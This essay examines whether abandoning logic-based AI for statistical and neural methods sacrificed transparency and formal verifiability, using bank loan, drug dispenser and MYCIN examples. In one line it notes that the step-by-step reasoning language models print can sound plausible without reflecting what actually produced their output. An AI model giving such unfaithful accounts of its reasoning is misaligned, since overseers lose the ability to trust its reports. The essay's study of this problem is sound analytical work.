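# Whether abandoning logic-based AI sacrificed transparency and verifiability

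## Logic-based AI, its replacement, and the meanings of transparency

Logic-based artificial intelligence, or logicist AI, is an approach that writes what a machine needs to know as sentences in a formal logic and uses deduction to determine what the machine does. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed it in 1959. It is a branch of symbolic AI, whose programs manipulate symbols that people can read. Symbolic AI led the field until the late 1980s, when methods that learn from data began to replace it, first statistical models and, after 2012, large neural networks. Critics of the change argue that AI gave up systems whose contents people could inspect and whose behaviour they could prove correct. Defenders reply that the old systems were never that clear, or that logic versus statistics is the wrong distinction. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use words such as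 "logic", "transparent" and "verified" to mean different things.

### Knowledge as sentences

Take a small bank with three rules for personal loans. A logicist would write each rule twice, once in English and once in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, their properties, and the words "all" and "some":

1. Anyone who missed a payment in the past year is a bad risk: MissedPayment(x) → BadRisk(x)
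2. Anyone whose debts exceed half their annual income is a bad risk: HighDebt(x) → BadRisk(x)
3. The bank refuses every bad risk: BadRisk(x) → Refuse(x)

The arrow means "if … then", and each sentence holds for every x. With one added fact about an applicant, HighDebt(Ana), the four sentences form a knowledge base, a set of stored statements kept separate from the program that reasons with them. Inference is any computation that produces a new sentence from stored ones. The most familiar inference rule, modus ponens, produces Q from "if P then Q" and P. Here it produces BadRisk(Ana) from rule 2 and the fact, and then Refuse(Ana) from rule 3.

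*Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1987) gives the standard reason to trust the result. An interpretation fixes which objects and relations the symbols stand for, and an interpretation that makes every sentence in the knowledge base Δ true is a model of Δ. If a sentence φ is true in every model of Δ, then Δ entails φ, written Δ ⊨ φ. If the inference rules can produce φ from Δ by rearranging symbols, then Δ proves φ, written Δ ⊢ φ. The rules are sound if Δ entails everything they prove from it. A machine cannot check every model, because there may be infinitely many, but it can rearrange symbols, and sound rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

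The guarantee does not cover the truth of the premises. The designer has to guess what the world contains, as Nilsson admits, and may guess wrong, so strictly speaking we should talk about the machine's beliefs rather than its knowledge. If a clerk mistyped Ana's debts, the decision to refuse her still follows logically from the incorrect figure.

McCarthy's reasons for using logic concerned flexibility and had little to do with auditing. In 1959 he proposed the "advice taker", a program that people could improve merely by telling it things, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1990) added that whoever supplies a fact need not know how, or whether, the program will use it. Inspection was largely a by-product of this approach, since one person can check a sentence that another has added.

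### Rules without the logic

Most of the working systems that people now remember as logic-based were expert systems, not logicist systems in this sense. Expert systems apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections, and XCON, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, both used rules much like the bank's.

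The likeness is partly a matter of how the rules are written. McCarthy (1989), in *Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic*, describes such a rule as having a pattern part and an action part. When the pattern matches the stored data, the program performs the action. The rule, he wrote, "embodies a fact only as part of a specific procedure". His example is that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain one already heard, but a pattern-action rule has one of these uses built in.

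The bank's rules are another example. Suppose an auditor learns that the bank did not refuse Ben. If the auditor reads the rules as logic, rule 3, "if bad risk, then refuse," entails that Ben is not a bad risk, and rules 1 and 2 then entail that he missed no payment and does not carry heavy debts. Rule 3 yields nothing about Ben when read as a pattern and an action, because it then runs only from bad risk to refusal.

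McCarthy arranged these differences as four levels. Programs at the lowest level contain no logical sentences. Programs at level two store sentences but draw conclusions by ad hoc methods, mostly run their rules in one direction, and may malfunction when someone adds a true sentence. Level three uses first-order logic with real deduction. McCarthy reported that it saw less practical use than level two because its programs tended to produce useless conclusions before reaching the one wanted. Level four, a store of general facts about the world that any program could use, was "still a goal" in 1990.

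So level three offers the strongest guarantee, but most of the practical use belongs to level two. MYCIN moved even further from deduction by attaching confidence scores to its rules that were not probabilities. Some expert systems also lacked a separate, readable store of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the earliest ones consisted entirely of procedural rules, and later systems could explain their conclusions because they separated knowledge from procedure. People who praise old AI for both the soundness of logic and the usefulness of expert systems are usually praising two different kinds of program.

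### Two replacements, twenty-five years apart

The move from logic to probability came first, in the late 1980s and the 1990s. In deductive logic, new premises never cancel an old conclusion, but in ordinary reasoning they often do. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, and we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logicists built "nonmonotonic" logics to handle such cases, and many hoped these logics would also provide a general way to reason under uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, numerical probability had become practical to compute with and clearly preferable for many applications by the end of the 1980s.

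The key invention was the belief network, or Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It is a graph, with probabilities, that shows which variables depend directly on which others. *Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2014) reproduces Pearl's example of a three-node network in which a burglary or an earthquake may set off a house alarm. A table gives the alarm a 0.8 chance of sounding after a burglary alone, 0.4 after an earthquake alone and 0.01 after neither. Over roughly the same years, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation, including some at IBM, replaced hand-written linguistic rules with probabilities estimated from recordings and text.

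Neural networks came second. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* dates the revival of neural networks to 1986 and adds that those with many layers remained very hard to train until the mid-2000s. The wider field came to accept the approach in 2012, when a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. Networks then grew larger. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, and calls the raw parameter values uninterpretable at that scale.

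The two moves may have reduced transparency by very different amounts. The move to probability replaced true and false with degrees of belief but left the statements themselves unchanged. Every node in the alarm network has a name, and every number is the probability of something a householder might ask about. The network's meaning is also exact because, as Russell points out, every well-formed network of this kind defines a single probability distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly classes belief networks as symbolic, though not logicist. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) likewise places graphs and causal models between the internal representations of a neural network and the explicit structure of a logic program.

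Belief networks did lose logic's ability to state a rule about "all" things of a kind. They work with a fixed list of variables, so a rule covering every house in a city has to be repeated for each house. This can leave a reader with far more to read. Russell says that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 pages in a logic without "all". Statistical speech models were also already long tables of estimated numbers that nobody would read through. But named variables disappeared only with neural networks, where no designer assigns a meaning to the units in the middle. Statistics is hard to blame for the whole loss of transparency, because the burglar alarm network is statistical too and is easy to understand.

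### Readable, traceable, predictable, verified

Suppose the bank now drops its rules and trains a tiny network on past decisions. The inputs are whether the applicant missed a payment (1 or 0) and the applicant's debts divided by annual income. Two inner units, A and B, each pass on their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The bank refuses the loan if the final output is above zero. The weights here are invented, but a trained network's would look no friendlier:

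| | Missed payment | Debts ÷ income | Unit A | Unit B | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1.1 | 2.0 | | | −0.6 |
| Unit B | −0.7 | 1.5 | | | −0.2 |
| Output | | | 1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Ana has missed no payments and has a debt ratio of 0.6. Unit A is 0.6, unit B is 0.7, and the output is 1.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.08. The bank refuses her, as it did under the rules.

A system is *readable* if it has parts that a person can read and that have a defined meaning. The three rules are readable in this sense. Anyone can read the figures in the table, but unit B has no defined meaning. It rises with debt, falls with a missed payment and counts in the applicant's favour, and no banking concept matches it. Héder observes in the research magazine ERCIM News that people can examine every bit of a learned model, so they lack understanding rather than access. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos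 of Model Interpretability*, calls nearly the same property "decomposability", meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

A system can be readable or unreadable whether it uses logic or learning. Nilsson remarks that if a designer replaced the names in a rule with codes such as G011 and G023, the machine would work exactly as before and its deductions would remain sound, but a human reader could not follow the rule. Lipton reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Each model is in effect one weighted sum of named items, such as the number of late payments. Lipton also warns against trusting such weights too far, because the apparent link between vaccination and flu risk, for example, can change sign depending on whether the model also includes age and immune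 deficiency.

A system is *traceable* if it can give a true record of the steps that led to a conclusion. In Ana's case, the rules' record goes from high debt to bad risk to refusal. The network's record, the arithmetic above, is also true, but it runs through A and B, so it gives her no reason she could contest. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowing what a program did on one run from knowing its algorithm and knowing its code, and argues that people can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

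A trace also differs from what the machine-learning literature usually means by an explanation, which Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes as a separate model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour. An explanation such as "People with high debts tend to be refused" might fit nearly all the bank's decisions without having played any part in Ana's. Similarly, *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* warns that the step-by-step reasoning language models print before an answer can sound plausible without reflecting what produced the output.

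A system is *predictable* if a person who has studied it can foresee what it will do. If an applicant has no missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.52, anyone can see that the rules refuse the loan. The network outputs about −0.05 and so grants it, which nobody could tell from a glance at the table. A system passes Lipton's related test, "simulatability", if a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time. This network passes because a person could do the calculations with a pencil, but a rulebook of many thousands of entries fails. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are no more intrinsically interpretable than linear models or decision trees. Size seems to matter at least as much as method for simulatability.

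*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. One specification might be that the bank refuses everyone who missed a payment. Rules 1 and 3 prove that the rule system meets it, and a short calculation proves the same for the network. If d is the debt ratio and the applicant has missed a payment, unit A contributes 0.7 + 2.8d to the output, unit B subtracts at most 1.2d, and the constant subtracts 0.2. The output is therefore at least 0.5 + 1.6d, which is positive for any debt ratio. This proof is complete even though nobody can say what the network's inner units represent. A second specification might be that the bank refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income. The rules meet this one, but the network fails it, with the applicant at 0.52 as a counterexample.

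Neither proof shows that the bank lends sensibly, because a program that refused every applicant would satisfy both specifications. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a model may provably meet its formal specification and still not do what its user intended. This applies to rules as well as networks.

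### Three claims inside the word "sacrifice"

In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, described as common the view that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, and less widely used. Calling this a sacrifice also implies that AI once had transparency and verifiability, that the change of method took them away, and that the field could have kept them. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

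Showing that a symbolic system with three rules had these properties is easy but proves very little. MIRI itself asks whether a comparison that favours 200 logical rules over a belief network of 200 nodes would still do so with 100,000 of each. The evidence has to come from systems of working size, and each property needs its own evidence. An expert system at McCarthy's level two, for example, may have been readable and traceable, but the soundness of a logic it did not use is no evidence that it was sound.

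AI may have lost transparency and verifiability because it took on more ambitious tasks, rather than because it changed methods. Recognising faces or translating novels may require millions of parts of whatever kind, and if so, a logic-based system that could do the same tasks would have been just as opaque. The claim that the change of method caused the loss also weakens to the extent that researchers can find readable structure in a network after training it.

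The claim that the loss was avoidable is the hardest of the three to establish, because it concerns systems that nobody built. Its defenders must show that a transparent alternative could have done the same work at a price someone would have paid. A 2009 study by Nusser, which MIRI quotes, found that methods with high predictive performance are usually hard to interpret and that interpretable methods are usually limited in performance. If that trade-off is inherent in the problems themselves, AI could not have gained its abilities without losing transparency. If it only reflects where the money and the researchers went, the critics have a case that the loss was avoidable.

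## The case that readable knowledge and provable behaviour were lost

People who regret the move away from logic-based AI usually point out that its designers could write down what a system knew in sentences a newcomer could read, and could then prove, before switching it on, that it would never do a certain thing. Critics doubt that anyone can do either for a large neural network. The argument grew out of a more modest question from McCarthy, who wanted to know how people would correct a machine that was wrong.

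### Correcting a machine by telling it things

McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), presented at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958, is the paper behind the advice taker. It observes that programmers mostly give computers orders, whereas people mostly describe a situation to each other and add a few orders about what they want. McCarthy granted that a machine carries out orders faster and that orders don't assume any previously stored information. But a description has logical consequences that the speaker need not spell out. Its effect also depends less on what the program already contains, so people can add an afterthought without studying the program first.

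McCarthy contrasted this with machines that learn by trying out arbitrary behaviours, whether represented as "nerve nets" (an early name for neural networks), Turing machines or ordinary computer programs. Very few of the possible behaviours are interesting, and a change that a person could describe in one sentence may have no simple counterpart inside the machine. He compared this to building a body from blueprints that mutate, where most mutations would produce a wart or parts that did not meet.

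This has held up poorly as a forecast of what networks could learn, but rather better as a complaint about correcting them, because no line in a table of weights corresponds to one mistaken belief that a pharmacist could cross out. Anyone can now tell a language model things in English, which is close to what McCarthy wanted, but no set of rules determines what follows from them. In a logic-based system, the inference rules determine exactly what follows from a new sentence, and people can work out at least some of those consequences in advance.

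### A drug dispenser in five clauses

Take an invented hospital ward that keeps its medicines in a locked cabinet. The cabinet opens a drawer only when its program has derived Release(p, d), meaning "release drug d to patient p". Nurses enter the facts. For each patient and drug the chart has one allergy box, which can hold "clear" or "allergic" but never both. The program runs the following clauses forwards, from conditions to conclusion, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

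1. If a doctor has ordered a drug and a pharmacist has checked the dose, the patient has a prescription: Ordered(p, d) ∧ DoseChecked(p, d) → Prescribed(p, d)
2. A patient with a prescription and a clear allergy box gets the drug: Prescribed(p, d) ∧ Clear(p, d) → Release(p, d)
3. Sepsis is an emergency: Sepsis(p) → Emergency(p)
4. An emergency patient gets any drug on the emergency list: Emergency(p) ∧ EmergencyDrug(d) → Release(p, d)
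5. A patient with an allergy to a drug does not get it: Allergic(p, d) → ¬Release(p, d)

Rosa needs penicillin. The program reaches its decision like this:

| Step | Sentence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordered(Rosa, penicillin) | Chart |
| 2 | DoseChecked(Rosa, penicillin) | Chart |
| 3 | Prescribed(Rosa, penicillin) | Steps 1 and 2, by clause 1 |
| 4 | Clear(Rosa, penicillin) | Chart |
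| 5 | Release(Rosa, penicillin) | Steps 3 and 4, by clause 2 |

The table is both a complete proof and an accurate record of what the program did. A nurse who doubts the decision can see which entries it rests on and check them.

Tom arrives with sepsis and an allergy to penicillin, a drug on the emergency list. The sepsis clause classifies him as an emergency, and the emergency clause then implies Release(Tom, penicillin). The allergy clause implies ¬Release(Tom, penicillin), so the knowledge base now contains a contradiction. In standard logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so a dispenser with a full deduction program could prove that any patient should receive anything in the cabinet. A reviewer can find this fault before such a patient arrives by comparing the emergency and allergy clauses and seeing that one patient might meet the conditions of both.

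Which of them should win is a medical question. Suppose the doctors decide in favour of the allergy clause and add a condition to clause 4, so that it becomes Emergency(p) ∧ EmergencyDrug(d) ∧ Clear(p, d) → Release(p, d). It is now possible to prove that the dispenser never releases a drug to a patient whose chart records an allergy to it:

- The drawer opens only if the program has derived Release(p, d).
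- Only the prescription clause and the emergency clause have Release as their conclusion, so any derivation of Release(p, d) must end with one of them. (The allergy clause mentions release only to deny it.)
- Both of those clauses require Clear(p, d).
- No clause has Clear as its conclusion, so Clear(p, d) can come only from the chart.
- If the chart records an allergy, the box holds "allergic" and therefore not "clear". Neither clause can run, and the drawer stays shut.

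The repaired clauses cannot contradict each other on any chart filled in this way, so the result would also hold for a program that used all of standard logic.

The proof doesn't depend on any particular patient or drug, so it also applies to future patients and to drugs not yet invented. It took only a few minutes' reading. With five hundred clauses, the proof need not be much longer, provided that still only two of them lead to release and none leads to "clear".

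The safety proof is in tension with what McCarthy liked about declarative sentences, which is that people can add one without knowing the others. Suppose someone adds a sixth clause that lets a consultant release any drug by signing for it. They need to know nothing about the other five clauses, but their addition voids the proof. Someone therefore has to check every new clause that has Release or Clear as its conclusion. Each check takes little effort, but the hospital has to keep making them if it wants both a machine that is easy to instruct and a proof of what that machine will never do.

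### What testing can establish

Suppose the hospital instead trains a neural network on several years of pharmacists' decisions. The network takes a chart and a requested drug and outputs "release" or "withhold". The team tests it on 10,000 requests for drugs the patient is allergic to, and it withholds the drug every time.

If those requests are a random sample of the ones the hospital will meet, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a hospital with 20,000 such requests a year, that could still mean up to about six wrong releases annually. A million flawless tests would lower that limit to about six in a century. No number of sampled tests can lower it to zero, and testing every possible input is impractical because a chart with only 40 yes-or-no entries has about a trillion possible forms. The calculation also stops applying when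 the ward stocks a new drug, because the old requests are no longer a random sample of the new ones.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, distinguish inductive from deductive grounds for trust. An inductive argument from successful trials can have only true premises and still reach a false conclusion about future behaviour, which is impossible for a valid proof with true premises.

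People who built safety-critical systems knew of this difference. Robertson (1997) introduced a journal issue on the subject in *Guest Editorial*, noting that neural methods require a different, statistical safety argument that must estimate how the system will cope with inputs outside its training. He did not treat this as disqualifying. He wrote that where hazards are unpredictable, it is sometimes impractical to understand precisely everything a system might do.

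It is possible to prove things about a network as well as test it. A few lines of algebra were enough for the small loan network described earlier. But that proof involved going through the weights one at a time, and large networks have billions of them.

### Clarity as a safety measure

In 1977, when few AI programs had left the laboratory, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden suggested that making programs "intelligible and explicit" was one way to keep humans in control. In a passage that MIRI quotes, she compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who learnt enough magic to set the brooms to work but not enough to stop them. She objected to procedures "whose aim and effect are obscure", which people can write by hand as well as produce with neural networks.

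Julia Galliers reached a similar view while studying a different problem, how machines with conflicting goals might come to cooperate. Galliers (1989), in *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*, set out the principles of such cooperation formally. She argued that readers can check a theory written as axioms for contradictions and for consequences that the English version did not suggest. In ordinary code, cooperation may be a property of the whole system, in which case nobody can isolate the part that produces it. The same problem would arise in the dispenser if its allergy check were scattered through a thousand lines of scheduling and stock control. However, Galliers was using logic to state a theory and left open what language a working program would use, so her argument supports readable specifications more directly than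 it supports logicist machines.

John Fox had worked on medical AI since 1975, as he recalls in Muehlhauser's interview *John Fox on AI safety* (2014). His *Safe expert systems* (1990) is subtitled "simulating experts or building formal theories?" In a 1993 passage that MIRI quotes, he pointed out that many branches of engineering had moved beyond purely empirical testing because their design theories were good enough to predict how a thing would fail before anyone built it. He thought formal specification and verification might make this possible for AI, but warned that such methods protect only against hazards that somebody has foreseen.

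Lucas (1995), in *Logic engineering in medicine*, argued more specifically that logic offers a hospital exact notions of consistency, soundness and completeness. An inference method is complete if it can derive everything that follows from the premises. The penicillin clash in the dispenser is a small example of why consistency matters.

Fox and his co-author Subrata Das made the longest version of the argument in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). They wrote that designers should ask of their systems not only "do they work?" but also "do they work for good reasons?" In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) explains that they came to logic because they worked in a cancer research institute, their software was for the care of real patients, and they wanted design tools with a formal foundation strong enough to give some guarantee of quality. The result was PROforma,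 a language for specifying agents in logic, with software for designing and testing them. One of the book's designs, the "domino" agent, can pass assumptions along with each item of data. Fox says it seemed to them that building on mathematical logic "had to be a good thing". His summary mentions many real medical applications but no comparison of their safety with that of systems built in other ways.

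By the mid-1990s neural networks, though tiny by today's standards, had become a serious alternative to logic-based AI. In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Whitby (1996) wrote that the safety problems of rule-based and search-based programs "are as nothing" beside those of neural networks and of programs produced by simulated evolution. These seemed to him inscrutable almost by definition. People can test such a program on a number of cases and know that it works, but typically they will never know exactly how.

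### A mortgage lender and an intensive care ward

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) makes the case in a way that people outside the field may find easiest to grasp. In its example, a bank uses a learned algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that it does not give the algorithm any applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten apparently equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black applicants.

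In a thought experiment by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, finding out why an algorithm made its decisions may be nearly impossible if it is a complicated neural network. If it is a Bayesian network or a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions learned from data, an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often auditors succeed. Both methods that Bostrom and Yudkowsky prefer here can be learned from data, and Bayesian networks are statistical. They object to unreadable models, and returning to logic is only one way to meet that objection.

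Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want algorithms to be predictable to the people they govern, much as courts follow precedent so that people know how a judge will treat the contracts they sign. But their discussion of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, shows how hard it is to make a system both predictable and capable. Although Deep Blue was not a neural network, its programmers could not foresee its moves. If they had supplied a good move for every position themselves, it would have played no better than they did. They could be confident only that its moves would tend towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that inspecting any general AI might likewise verify what it is trying to do, but not which solution it will find.

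A system becomes less predictable as its abilities surpass its makers', whatever method they used. It can still be possible to prove things about its behaviour. Nobody could say where Deep Blue would move next, but that would not weaken a proof that it never makes an illegal move. "Never release a drug to a patient with a recorded allergy" is the same type of guarantee, and the critics' case is strongest for guarantees like these.

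Bringsjord and colleagues propose that robots should perform only those actions "that can be proved ethically permissible" in a deontic logic, a logic with symbols for obligation and permission. People choose the ethical code, which the logic makes precise.

Their example has two robots in an intensive care ward. One looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. The other looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive medicine to save the hospital money. The researchers wrote four candidate codes as formulas and asked whether they could prove from each one that neither act takes place. They could do so only with the code that forbids both acts. A code that forbids only the delay leaves the first robot free to switch off the life support.

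Stated this simply, the result is modest, and it depends on the researchers' stated assumption that the robots carry out their strict obligations. Still, people could compare the four codes before any robot entered the ward, which observing the robots afterwards would not have allowed. Many automated provers use a method called resolution, whose output is "generally impenetrable to human beings", so the researchers chose natural deduction, which is closer to how mathematicians argue.

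They list several difficulties themselves. One is that people break rules. Suppose a surgeon called Jones ought to operate, and that it ought to be the case that if he operates, he tells the patient he will. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient he will. Jones does not operate. This situation is ordinary, but standard deontic logic concludes from it that Jones both ought and ought not to tell the patient. Another difficulty is speed, although they thought that a working system would need at most about four million formulas and that provers could handle this many.

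Their method also doesn't work where nobody can write down an ethical code. From this they draw their boldest conclusion, that engineers should not put robots into life-or-death situations unless someone can state the governing principles in plain language. On this view, even a capable system should not be used in those situations until it has a specification.

The field moved away from logic-based AI. Bringsjord had defended the logicist programme since at least Bringsjord and Zenzen's *In Defense of Hyper-Logicist AI* (1991), and in *The logicist manifesto* (2008) he proposed that logic-based AI become a field of its own, entirely separate from neural networks and related approaches.

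### The proposal to invest in transparent methods

Later versions of the argument can cite models already in use. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that people rely on learned models for critical predictions in healthcare and criminal justice, and that users cannot see how most of these models work internally. Much of what the critics ask for is also standard in established safety engineering. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the usual safety assessment of an engineered system includes hazard analysis, specification and verification. These steps are hard to complete if the designer cannot explain what the parts of the system do.

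In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, summarised a common view of AI transparency for the institute. On this view, testing a black box gives some confidence in it, but a design that people can inspect allows further methods of checking, and many of the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect. He drew on Nusser's point that a wrong decision in safety-related work is often impossible to put right, so reliability should come before capability. Muehlhauser wrote that the view suggests a policy in which people could "invest disproportionately in transparent AI methods", and also in techniques for making opaque methods easier to inspect. He called this an opportunity for differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to riskier ones.

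Muehlhauser's proposal is milder than Bringsjord's. Funding work to make opaque methods clearer is worthwhile only if people keep using those methods, so he was not asking the field to return to logic. He was also unsure whether logic would keep its advantage at 100,000 rules. But his proposal treats the balance between clear and opaque methods as a choice made by funders and researchers, and calling the loss a sacrifice assumes that there was such a choice.

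### What the argument takes for granted

The argument's weak points came up as soon as McCarthy finished speaking at Teddington, when the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". McCarthy's example was a program whose user is at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. From premises about places, walking and driving, the program deduces its first instruction, to walk to the car.

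Bar-Hillel first objected to McCarthy's use of the word "at". McCarthy's premises made the relation transitive, so if the desk is at home and home is at the county, the desk is at the county. Bar-Hillel argued that if "at" means "close to", everything would soon be close to everything else. McCarthy answered that "at" was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it. This is a fair answer, but in giving it McCarthy conceded that a symbol's meaning comes from the people who use it.

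The dispenser is as vulnerable to a false entry as the bank was to the clerk's mistyped figure. If a hurried nurse mistakenly enters "clear" for Tom, the drawer opens. Logicists did little work on how facts about the world get turned into symbols. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, a 2024 paper from Bringsjord's own group, acknowledges that the history of logicist AI contains no deep treatment of perception. Facts from several sources also soon become inconsistent. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) write in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* that inconsistency is close to guaranteed when logic-based agents report their findings to one another.

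Bar-Hillel then pointed out that the premises left out, among other things, whether a taxi might be cheaper, whether the traveller could cancel the flight, and even what time it was. He said that making the argument deductively sound would make it many orders of magnitude more complex. The dispenser has a similar gap. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, but no clause connects the two. If Tom's box for penicillin holds "allergic" and his box for amoxicillin holds "clear", the program will release amoxicillin to him, and the theorem will still be true. A pharmacist would notice the missing clause, but only because the chemistry of penicillins is well known. Robertson thought the methods of knowledge engineering were often precise enough, and that the trouble was that people applied them to problems they understood only imperfectly.

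Bar-Hillel called another question decisive: how a machine with human competence, which would need countless millions of facts, could pick out the few that matter to the problem in hand. The proof about the dispenser was easy to find because it involved only five clauses. McCarthy knew that a program would take too long if it applied its deduction routine to every fact it held. He sketched a way of filing facts under the goals they serve and left the details for another paper.

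McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a far more complex model. Unlike Bar-Hillel, he thought the small example contained all the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved them there.

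## The reply that readable rules explained little

The drug dispenser's five clauses seem to explain themselves because the reader supplies most of the explanation. Everyone knows why a patient who is allergic to penicillin shouldn't be given it, so the clauses can leave the reason out. Sceptics reply to the critics that real rule-based systems relied on their readers in the same way, and that the gaps appeared as soon as somebody without the right background asked for reasons. MYCIN is the best test of this because its designers at Stanford built it to answer questions about its own reasoning, and a member of the team later studied what the answers left out.

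### Typing WHY

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify the organism behind an infection, it collected the rules whose conclusions named an organism and checked their conditions. If it could not yet settle a condition, it made that condition a new goal and checked the rules for it. Where rules did not help, it prompted the physician, who could either answer or type WHY to ask the reason for the question.

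Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article he published in 1983, reproduces a consultation about a patient called J. Smith, who has meningitis. Question 23 is whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. The physician types WHY three times in a row, and each time MYCIN displays the rule that made it need the answer:

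| Question MYCIN is trying to settle | Rule it displays |
|---|---|
| Is Smith a compromised host? | Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed |
| Is Smith immunosuppressed? | Rule 395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| Has Smith received corticosteroids? | Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and Smith is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) |

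Corticosteroids are drugs that dampen the immune system. The numbers are MYCIN's certainty factors. The display also shows that the first three conditions of Rule 543 already hold, so only the steroid condition is unresolved. The physician answers NO to question 23. Rules 343 and 395 then lead to the conclusion that Smith has had no steroids, so Rule 543 fails on its fourth condition. When the physician later asks whether MYCIN considered steroids, the program displays that this condition was already known to be false. A further question shows that this came from Rule 395.

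The companion command, HOW, worked in the other direction, from a conclusion to its grounds. In a consultation printed in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a physician asks how MYCIN established that an organism can grow with or without oxygen, and the reply cites Rule 027. When the physician asks how it established the result of a stain test, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question the physician had answered.

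These answers came from a record that MYCIN built as it ran, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node contains a goal and the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, including the reason any rule failed. MYCIN could therefore also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reported that the rule required a round organism, whereas this one was a rod.

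In the Smith consultation, MYCIN never asked whether Smith was taking steroids. It inferred with complete certainty that he was not, from a "no" to a much broader question. A physician who forgot that steroids make a patient a compromised host would have disabled Rule 543 without noticing. A careful reader can trace how this would happen through the three WHYs.

But they do not show why steroids should point to *E. coli*. The program internally translated WHY as a request to find the rule that needed the information and the goal that rule served, and it could not answer the question in any other sense.

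### A rule about children's teeth

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its rules: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. (In his later recollections the age is 7.) He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct. In April 1975 he wrote an essay about this difficulty.

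In a young child, tetracycline binds to growing bone and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. This is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should choose another drug. The knowledge base contained only the child's age and the prohibition, without the reasoning that connects them.

A doctor who knows the reason for a rule can work out when to break it. If a child has an infection that is likely to be fatal and no other drug will work, treating it matters more than avoiding stained teeth. Clancey argued that MYCIN couldn't make this judgment because its rule didn't include the harm to be weighed against the infection. He gave a similar example from an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. The fungus normally infects people who have visited the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried it to patients who hadn't been there. A rule linking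 the disease to travel fails in these cases, though someone who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of them.

Clancey's interviews suggest that some of the reasons MYCIN lacked were missing from the experts' own working knowledge, not thrown away by the programmers. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that the justification had clearly played no part in their thinking. Experts skip the intermediate steps because these are the same in every case. A more expressive language would therefore not have captured those missing reasons.

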